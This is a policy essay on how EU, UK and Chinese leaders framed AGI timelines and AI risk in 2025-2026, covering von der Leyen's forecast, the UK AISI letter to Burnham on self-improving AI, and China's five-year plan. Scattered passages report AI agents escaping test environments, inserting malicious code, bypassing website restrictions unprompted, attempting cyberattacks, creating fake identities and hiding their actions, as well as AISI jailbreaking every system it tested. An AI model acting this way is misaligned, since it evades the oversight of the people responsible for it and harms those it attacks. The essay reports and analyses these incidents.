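So she used a forecast to argue that forecasts are unreliable. If the EU's expectations about AI had been wrong by 24 years, it would be foolish to fix spending until 2034 on the basis of new ones. She could nearly have made that point with the floods alone, and it would stand even if AI didn't approach human reasoning in 2026. The EU would then have been wrong about AI twice, which would be another reason to keep the budget flexible.

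But she still made a prediction, because she said "we expect" and gave a year without hedging. It is harder to say what she predicted, because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test. DeepSeek's R1 had outscored the average human entrant in a hard mathematics competition months before she spoke, so on a narrow reading AI had already approached human reasoning. On a broad reading, AI would have to reason nearly as well as people about almost everything, which is close to AGI.

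Others then made the claim stronger. The regulatory news service MLex used "reach" where she had said "approach" in the summary it published with *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The headline of Combs's article, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, mentions superintelligence, but her speech contains neither that word nor "AGI".

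She had been much more careful eighteen months earlier, at the British government's AI safety summit. "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," she said in her *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), adding that some people expected them in five years and others did not. She called for "objective scientific checks and balances", with public money and supercomputers for independent scientists, and for a European AI Office that would work with them. By May 2025 she was giving a single year, and she did not say which scientists had checked it.

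### The request for documents

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group in Dublin, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask what evidence the Commission had for the year. The answer took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian news article. The Commission cited the scientific literature and its staff's professional knowledge, and named Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal.

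Most accounts of the affair mention only the three executives. Bengio's name matters because he doesn't run an AI company and has spent years warning about the technology's dangers. But he probably wasn't the source of the date. An international expert panel he led had concluded in its first report that AI was moving very fast but that it wasn't clear where it was going, according to The Logic's *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. That supports the claim that progress had sped up, but not that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The year is much more likely to have come from Amodei, who had given 2026 or 2027 as the most likely time for AI smarter than almost all humans, or from the other executives.

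At least one link in the reply had been generated with ChatGPT, the ICCL said in a complaint to the European Ombudsman reported by RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. This raises the possibility that someone at the Commission looked for supporting quotations after the ICCL had asked for them, though it does not prove that a chatbot wrote the reply. In that case the list would show how officials defended the sentence, but the speechwriter might have got the idea elsewhere, such as from a newspaper or a colleague.

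### The letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, examine AI companies' marketing claims carefully, and seek impartial scientific evidence in future. MLex counted 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America, and within days there were more than 200. Their fields included computer science, psychology, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

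The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". In the opening of the letter, which the blogger peberanek reproduces in the post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they said that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, but did not mention Bengio. They described the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and said that repeating them would damage Europe's credibility and help inflate a speculative bubble. They also feared that Commission staff would become less able to judge AI companies' claims just as they began to regulate those companies.

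A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson also said that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years earlier. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," the spokesperson said.

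This is a sensible position, but it isn't what von der Leyen had said. The two statements are consistent only if approaching human reasoning falls well short of human-level AI, a distinction she didn't draw in May. In practice, the spokesperson replaced her forecast with an argument for taking precautions, which would have been enough for the speech.

### Is a seller's forecast worthless?

The signatories were right about the executives' interests. Amodei and Altman need investors to believe in rapid progress, and Huang sells the chips that make it possible. But a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Company heads also know things that outsiders don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform and how much they are about to spend on the next ones. Their claims are like an oil company's estimate of its own reserves, which an investor would discount and want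 audited but would be unwise to ignore.

Benjamin Todd's check of recent forecasts found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, which suggests a modest discount for their short-range forecasts of what models will be able to do. His check is weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level reasoning, which nobody has yet been able to score. The three executives also should not count as independent sources, since they work in one industry and gain from the same expectations.

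The signatories also set a standard that no forecast could meet. They contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive. A prediction that human-level reasoning is fifty years away would also fail this standard.

Their argument about procedure was stronger. The Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If it accepts these companies' predictions about AI without checking them, it may also accept their claims about which rules are practical. A week later, two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), made the argument again in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* and added a second example. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had said that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence. They wrote that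 he had also offered no evidence and had endorsed Huang in the same speech.

### The 2050 baseline

The letter focused on the second half of von der Leyen's comparison, but the first half is just as poorly supported. She gave no source for the belief that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and her "we" could mean the Commission, the governments that negotiated the budget or people in general.

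An official summarising expert opinion in 2020 might fairly have said "around 2050". The 2020 Metaculus forecast and the 2016 AI Impacts survey both gave later dates, but for something more demanding than approaching human reasoning.

The size of the change was not unusual either. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus date moved about 37 years earlier, compared with 24 years for von der Leyen's. Her claim stands out because her new date was 2026, while Metaculus's was about 2033.

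In May 2025, an independent adviser could have told her that every group of forecasters in a comparison 80,000 Hours made in March expected AGI sooner than it had before. But the adviser could also have told her that most of the AI researchers in a survey published in March doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI at all.

The adviser could have used this to write instead that AI had improved much faster than people expected in 2020, and that serious estimates of when it would match human reasoning now ranged from the next year or two to the second half of the century. That range would have supported her case for flexibility better than a single date did, because a budget has to work across the whole range.

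### What the Commission did

In July 2025, von der Leyen proposed a €2 trillion EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she described it as "more flexible", with more money for the EU's capacity to respond. The proposal closely followed the argument of her May speech. In May she had also announced a European Competitiveness Fund to bring together investment in AI, space, defence, clean technology and biotechnology.

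The budget's timing does not fit the forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Spending could not start until 2028, at least a year too late, and in November 2026 the EU was still negotiating the budget. The demand for flexibility also had a more ordinary explanation. Euronews (2025) reported that the proposal was strongly shaped by the experience of von der Leyen's first term, which included the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine.

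The Commission's spending on computing fits the belief better, but it began before the speech. In February 2025 von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU would contribute €50 billion and that the rest would come from pledges, including those of more than 60 European companies. The Commission now plans seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies could train advanced models, and is raising around €30 billion for them.

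The Commission's AI Continent plan does mention AGI. Shrishak and Birhane quote it as saying that the next frontier models are "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". This is better evidence of what the Commission believed than an example in a speech, because staff wrote the plan to justify a programme. But the quoted passage describes only progress towards AGI and gives no date for reaching it.

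Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation does harm. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and data centres in Ireland already used 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024. These harms are real, but it's doubtful that the AGI forecast caused them. A government that expected AI to remain a useful tool for factories and hospitals would also want more computing power, and would have to decide whether it was worth the electricity.

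The Commission's record on the AI Act is harder to reconcile with von der Leyen's sentence. In 2025, when businesses and several member states were asking for a delay, a spokesperson replied at a European Commission briefing, "There is no stop the clock." Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU later postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they would apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028.

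An official who really expected machines to reason almost like people in 2026 should have expected employers to start letting them make such decisions soon afterwards. Postponing the safeguards until after 2026 makes sense only if the official doubted the forecast or thought the rules were not ready.

The delay did not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter most if AGI is close. These duties were due to start in August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce them a year later. The risks that companies must address include "loss of control". *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people for enforcement. They can interview company staff, and the Commission can fine a company or shut it out of the EU market. Bengio signed a letter asking von der Leyen to use these powers fully,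 according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

### What she said in 2026

By 2026 von der Leyen's most pressing problem was getting access to the best models. In May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June the US authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models. Days later von der Leyen told G7 leaders, with Amodei in the room, that Europeans and Americans had a mutual interest in using the best AI safely. "We test planes before flying them," Reuters quoted her as saying. She wrote on X that AI was developing exponentially, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*, but exponential growth does not show when AI will reach any particular ability.

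Her strongest warning came on 16 September, in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She said that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible". Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she expected adversaries to have such hacking tools "soon". She also warned about models that help to build better versions of themselves, and cited AI agents that had escaped from test environments or inserted malicious code. This time she did not give a year for any of these developments.

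She again relied on company executives, which was much what the scientists had objected to ten months before. She said the heads of the most advanced firms, whom she did not name, had told the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She argued that if the people who develop the technology speak so clearly, "we should too", according to the German text in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI*.

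The evidence was better than in 2025, however. She could point to incidents that had already happened, and a company that asks to be slowed down is less obviously advertising than one that promises human-level reasoning. It still has an interest in the outcome, since a slower race could benefit whichever company is ahead. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", but set no date for the meeting.

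In the same speech she said Europe did not need to develop frontier AI to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, called this a major shift from her 2025 speech, which described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The new plan was to use AI in areas where European companies have good data, such as health and manufacturing.

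In November the EU's national leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. With one independent scientist and one AI seller, this was a more balanced group than the Commission's 2025 list.

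By 30 November von der Leyen had partly changed her mind about the frontier. Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty* reported that she told reporters Europe might be behind in building the best models and that "we need to speed up here". She said that if Europe relied on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others". As reasons, she mentioned the American restrictions of June and a Chinese proposal in October to control exports of model weights, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, a Turkish report of the same press conference. She also said there could be no more delay on the gigafactories.

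Speeding up European work on frontier models is difficult to reconcile with helping the leading laboratories to slow down, unless she meant only that Europe should catch up while the others waited. It is unclear from her plans whether she meant this. Jim Hagemann Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI, proposed that day that Europe raise its share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței artificiale* reported that the Commission will review progress in March 2027.

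A few days later, when the year of her forecast was almost over, she told an AI conference in a video message that Europe's biggest obstacle would be "how our societies adapt" rather than technology. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reported her remarks in Romanian.

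## The United Kingdom: from technology ministers to the Prime Minister

British ministers began to talk about AI in much more alarming terms in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced "the age of super intelligence", and on 2 December, when a radio station asked him about human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried". Between those dates the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The institute's directors thought AI could advance beyond human control but called themselves "highly uncertain". The closest any of these officials came to giving a date was the directors' view that progress could speed up considerably in 2027.

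### Sunak's institute and Kyle's doubts

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month he hosted the Bletchley Park summit. When von der Leyen called at the summit for independent scientific checks on AI, Sunak was already setting up the institute to carry them out. Eastern Eye recalled in 2026 that critics had argued the institute might slow innovation or repeat work AI companies were already doing.

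The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave several reasons for creating the institute. Companies' own safety research followed no common standard, only governments could run tests that drew on national security secrets, and ministers needed to understand the technology better before they could regulate it. The government wanted to avoid being "caught off guard" by progress, which is a reason to run tests whether AGI is years or decades away. Sunak still defended the institute on these grounds in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that companies couldn't be left to "mark their own homework".

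Labour won the 2024 election, and Peter Kyle became science secretary. That autumn, he said people constantly asked him how AI would affect their jobs. He told Fraser, in *I don’t wake up thinking, "Today is the day..."*, that he had sat with the people creating the frontier models, and none of them could say what their technology would be able to do in three months' time.

Kyle was partly joking to avoid a hard question, but he had a point. If a developer can't describe next quarter's model, its predictions for 2030 are doubtful. Long-range forecasts can still be useful, because a trend is often easier to predict than a single product. The length of tasks that AI models could complete, as measured by METR, had risen fairly steadily for years, even though individual models often surprised people.

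In 2025 the government renamed Sunak's body the AI Security Institute. Kyle wrote to parliamentarians about its work and cited the expert report led by Yoshua Bengio. He argued for precaution, saying the government had to consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew their full extent.

### Narayan's autumn

Narayan, a former technology investor, became a junior minister for AI in September 2025. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* described him as familiar with the arguments about catastrophe but "certainly not" a doomer. In public he mostly discussed how Britain could adopt AI and spread the benefits. When AISI published its first report on frontier AI trends that December, he praised it for putting "evidence, not speculation" first, according to the science department's release *Inaugural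 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

His main theme was British control of technology. In *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, Narayan (2026) told entrepreneurs in February, "We need to get to the front of the bus," meaning that Britain had to own more technology before it could influence the technology's direction. He left others to judge the risk of losing control over AI. The House of Lords Library quoted him as saying that "many experts" took the risk seriously.

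Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and brought Narayan into the cabinet. According to Mint's *Who is Indian-origin MP Kanishka Narayan?*, no AI minister had held cabinet rank before. Burnham had said little about AI by then.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years. Asked about Coxon at Labour's annual conference, Narayan said that ministers had to take such fears seriously when they came from people in the laboratories. But he was much more focused on present risks, particularly hacking. He added that the "logical loops" needed to turn these into a threat to human existence were "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries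 to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Fortune).

On 1 October he went further and complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster. He wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

Eleven days later, in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the choices people made now mattered "as we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He probably did not mean that machines far beyond human ability were at most a short way off, which would have been the boldest claim a British minister made that autumn. He did not define the term, and the machines he went on to describe would help scientists find medicines, give care workers more time with people and make businesses more productive.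 He could have said "the age of AI", the phrase in the speech's title, without weakening the speech. Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the official American name for all AI less than two weeks before, and Narayan may have picked up the term from him.

Later in the speech, Narayan made a more useful prediction. "It seems likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached," he said, according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. An OpenAI agent with the harmless task of finding out about public spending on medicines had come up against restrictions on an Australian government website and, without being told to, found another way in. About six weeks after the speech, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

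He spoke about extinction on 2 December, two days after Burnham's evidence. Times Radio asked whether he agreed with an expert who had said the possibility kept her awake at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied. He immediately moved on to what he called the "most chronic risk", that Britain would again fail to build its own technology and depend on foreign companies, as LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reported.

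Narayan described extinction as a remote possibility in late September and as a serious worry in early December. He might have changed his mind after reading AISI's letter, or he might have been following the prime minister's position. Both remarks could also be honest, because people worry about unlikely disasters. He gave no probability or date on either occasion. His policy hardly changed, since in February he had also wanted Britain to own more of its technology.

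### The letter to Burnham

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by the institute's two directors, is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. The business magazine Inc. Russia described the evidence in detail. It came from three years of AISI research and from data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups had shared.

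The directors were mainly concerned with how much of the companies' own research AI now does. At Anthropic, Claude models under human supervision did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the research. Anthropic had not yet seen a model developed with no human involvement.

The average researcher at OpenAI was managing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At OpenAI's customer prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding company shares.

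These numbers show that the companies use AI far more than they used to, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going, since agents can do six days' work that produces nothing useful. A price list also shows what the agents' computing would cost a customer, which can be very different from what it was worth to OpenAI.

The directors feared that automation would lead to recursive self-improvement and that changes that used to take years could then happen much faster. They thought automation might speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

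They also described a danger that would arise well before AI could do research alone. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This seems the most persuasive part of the argument, because it requires only that current trends continue for a while.

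Governments might also learn about this late, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them.

The directors acknowledged that they could be wrong. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress. Interpreting ambiguous results is a large part of a scientist's job, and the models' inability to do this by themselves could also slow progress. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own internal estimates.

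### From "highly uncertain" to "tipping point"

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out the directors' conclusion: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quoted the letter's statements that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

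Burnham's own wording was firmer, and it varied during the day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarised him as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI develops with little or no human involvement, and that this "would be a tipping point". It also quoted his statement that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He told the MPs "we're at the tipping point", according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press article published by WSOC-TV.

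The release and his remarks to the committee also differed on what would tip. In the release, it was AI's ability to improve itself without human direction. He told the committee that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", which is about the balance between good and harm. Self-improvement would be a technical event that somebody could in principle observe inside a company, while people could argue for years about whether the balance had tipped towards harm.

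The press release was less accurate than what Burnham told MPs. It leaves out the words "highly uncertain" and describes frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", although Benjamin Todd found that the heads of the AI companies had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

Burnham was more open about his source than von der Leyen had been in 2025. He named it and had it published the same afternoon, while the Commission took about three months to explain where its forecast came from. Burnham also told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

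### What AISI knew for itself

Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. His office attributed his view that AI might soon develop without people to conversations with AISI and the company heads.

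Two phone calls on a Saturday probably did not produce the letter's conclusions, since the directors were drawing on years of work, but the calls may have influenced how strongly Burnham spoke. Amodei had been campaigning for a slower pace since September, and on the day of the hearing he announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer.

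The companies' more important role was supplying the figures. AISI can test a model, but it cannot watch Anthropic's researchers at work, so it had to accept the company's estimate of how much of the research Claude does. The letter's central claim, that recursive self-improvement is closer, therefore depends heavily on self-reported information from two companies that sell AI agents.

AISI had much better evidence of its own about safety techniques. Its staff got past the protections of every system they tested for the December 2025 report. But the protections were improving. Finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next. In more recent tests, according to Eastern Eye, AISI found systems attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding what they had done, all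 without being told to.

AISI also measured hacking ability directly, using task lengths much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system.

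ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* presents the doubling times as the basis for Burnham's warning. They are good evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous in the hands of a hacker, but weaker evidence that it will soon design its own successors, because breaking into a network and deciding which experiment to run next are different skills. AISI cautioned in May that its results did not show how the rate of progress would change, when AI would reach a particular threshold, or how models would perform against well-defended systems.

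AISI also needs the companies' permission to test anything. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI had regained access by mid-October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts and about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it is not fully independent of a company that can shut it out for weeks.

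### What Burnham announced

Burnham gave evidence a week after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the measures he announced deal with both that kind of attack and self-improving AI. The table groups the measures by their main purpose.

| Measure | What it involves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations and reviews | An inquiry into the attack, an expert-led review of its lessons and a rapid check of every department's defences | Cyberattacks |
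| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, with serious attacks reported within 24 hours | Cyberattacks |
| Amendment to the bill | A commitment to review whether the rules should cover government services | Cyberattacks |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Better defences for businesses and the public, with publication due on 9 December | Cyberattacks |
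| £500 million in the Budget | Tests of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Both |
| AI cabinet committee | A group of ministers, chaired by Burnham, on AI's opportunities and dangers | Both |
| AISI standards | Proposals for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | Self-improving AI |
| "Manchester Compact" | A G20 agreement on AI safety, planned for November 2027 | Self-improving AI |

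The measures against cyberattacks are more definite. They include a bill with fines and several reviews that Burnham could order himself. But they address criminals using AI as a tool, which is a different problem from AI that escapes human control. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He told the committee that the attack on the department was "enabled using AI tools", but his office said only that its speed and nature suggested this, and nobody had yet established who was behind it.

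The £500 million is harder to classify because the government did not say how much would go to testing frontier AI and how much to protecting schools and hospitals. It adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review. Narayan oversees a separate £500 million fund for British AI start-ups, described in Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*.

The measures on self-improving AI all depend on other people's agreement. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to adopt four "guardrails":

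- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these responds most directly to AISI's warning, but the directors had just told Burnham that nobody could reliably show how to achieve it with much more capable systems. The second and third would be easier to carry out and would correct a weakness in the letter, which relied on figures that outsiders couldn't check.

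### No frontier AI law

On 30 November, Burnham's office did not promise a law on frontier AI. Labour had promised one in its 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In October 2025, Transformer still described an AI bill as forthcoming. Hansen's article *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, in the left-wing magazine Chartist, complains that Starmer's government abandoned the pledge in favour of a much weaker bill on regulation and growth. After the Hugging Face attack, a parliamentary committee wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether they were considering legal requirements.

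Narayan answered in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which left ministers to decide when that was. He argued that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. He cited the factory inspectorate, which was created in 1833 after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed, and which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison also weakens his case, because the inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI has none. The standards its directors plan to draft, on monitoring models, automated research and risk management, will be voluntary.

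Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give AISI a right to see what it now has to request. American companies might respond by keeping their best models out of Britain, as Washington had already made Anthropic do in June. Narayan also pointed out that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself from them. A law would still apply to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

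Speed is another difficulty. Kyle complained in 2024 that Britain's online safety law had taken five years to pass. If AI research accelerates in 2027, a bill that slow would come too late, and even the Manchester Compact could, because G20 leaders won't meet to sign it until that November. Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world couldn't wait for the summit. He would also need Trump's agreement to the compact, and Ahmed reported in September that the White House had warned G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules.

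## China's leaders and ministries

China belongs to the G20, so Burnham's compact would need its support too. No senior Chinese official seems to have said in public when AGI might arrive. Several official documents use a term that can mean either AGI or the kind of AI that companies already sell, and specialists disagree about which the leadership means. Chinese officials have been much clearer about the danger of AI escaping human control. In September 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, agreed with Trump to hold talks on AI's risks, although the two governments use different names for them.

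### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means roughly "general" or "universal". The full phrase can mean AI with the mental range of a person, but it can also mean AI that is useful for many different jobs, such as a chatbot that can translate a letter and check a spreadsheet.

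The Politburo, a group of 24 senior party leaders, first used the Chinese term for AGI in a public statement in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translated the leaders as saying that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and to preventing risks. Global Times (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, wrote "universal artificial intelligence" in an English article that also mentioned the party's plans for electric cars, so its readers would have seen AGI as one more industry that the party wanted to develop. Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, wrote "AGI" and reported that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about it. Someone who read only their article would have thought that AGI was starting to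 worry Xi.

A few months later the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, explained the term by contrasting general AI with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) takes this as a sign that the leaders did not mean AGI in the American sense. But in the passage he quotes, the newspaper wrote that general AI was "also known as strong AI" and could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar problems, as people do, and solve them creatively. No chatbot of 2023 could do this reliably, so the newspaper seems to have meant something well beyond existing products, even if it did not mean a machine that could do nearly everyone's job.

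### One sentence in the five-year plan

The term appeared again in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities up to 2030. One sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and AI for robots, and ends with a clause about *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators have given that clause quite different meanings. English versions appear in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the state news agency; Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, from a consultancy; and DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the plan, in which the writer Johanna Costigan translated the clause.

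| Translator | English version | What the government would be exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" | How to build AI about as capable as a person |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | Either, depending on the reader |
| Costigan | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" | How to make AI useful for more tasks |

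Costigan argues that *tongyong* describes what the tool is for, whereas American definitions of AGI refer to human-like intelligence. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, has also preferred "general purpose AI" in its translations, because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable system.

The rest of the passage makes AGI the more likely meaning. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the drafters next tell officials to promote "general-purpose large models" along with models for particular industries. The Chinese word for "general-purpose" is also *tongyong*. Those models already exist, and the drafters wanted more of them. But they wanted only to explore the paths to general AI, which suggests they were thinking of something nobody had built.

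"Explore", the plan's verb for AGI, is weak beside the "decisive breakthroughs" it calls for in computer chips. Trivium thinks the word shows doubt that making current models bigger is the only route to more general AI, or reluctance to base national strategy on a disputed concept. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, points out that the AGI clause takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. AI as a whole gets far more attention. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who also commented for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of it, up from six in the previous plan.

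Trivium called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That claim depends on how the Chinese term is translated, since Chan found the same term in the government's 2017 AI plan, in a passing reference to mathematical theory.

The government also published its work report for 2026 that month, and Costigan found no mention of AGI in it. She infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal that belongs in a five-year plan but not in a list of the year's tasks. The omission is good evidence about when officials expect AGI, because an official who expected it in 2027 would probably have given ministries tasks to prepare for it in 2026.

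### Applications first

Xi's own remarks on AI are mostly about putting it to use. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the session that Chinese AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications". He told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, use AI to speed up science, and modernise traditional industries. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of dangers and respond to emergencies.

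The published summary does not mention AGI. Xi may have said more in private, but officials throughout the country take their priorities from summaries like this one. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session concluded that China thought it could win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without racing to "elusive" AGI.

The "AI Plus" policy, which the government issued in August 2025, follows the same approach. It sets targets for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the policy and compared it to "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread internet technology through the economy.

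Local governments have used the disputed term more freely. Within weeks of the Politburo's 2023 statement, the city of Beijing published measures to promote "general artificial intelligence". Heide describes four parts:

- subsidised computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre
- more training data, from a partnership with nine initial members
- research on reasoning, on AI that acts by itself, and on alternatives to current methods
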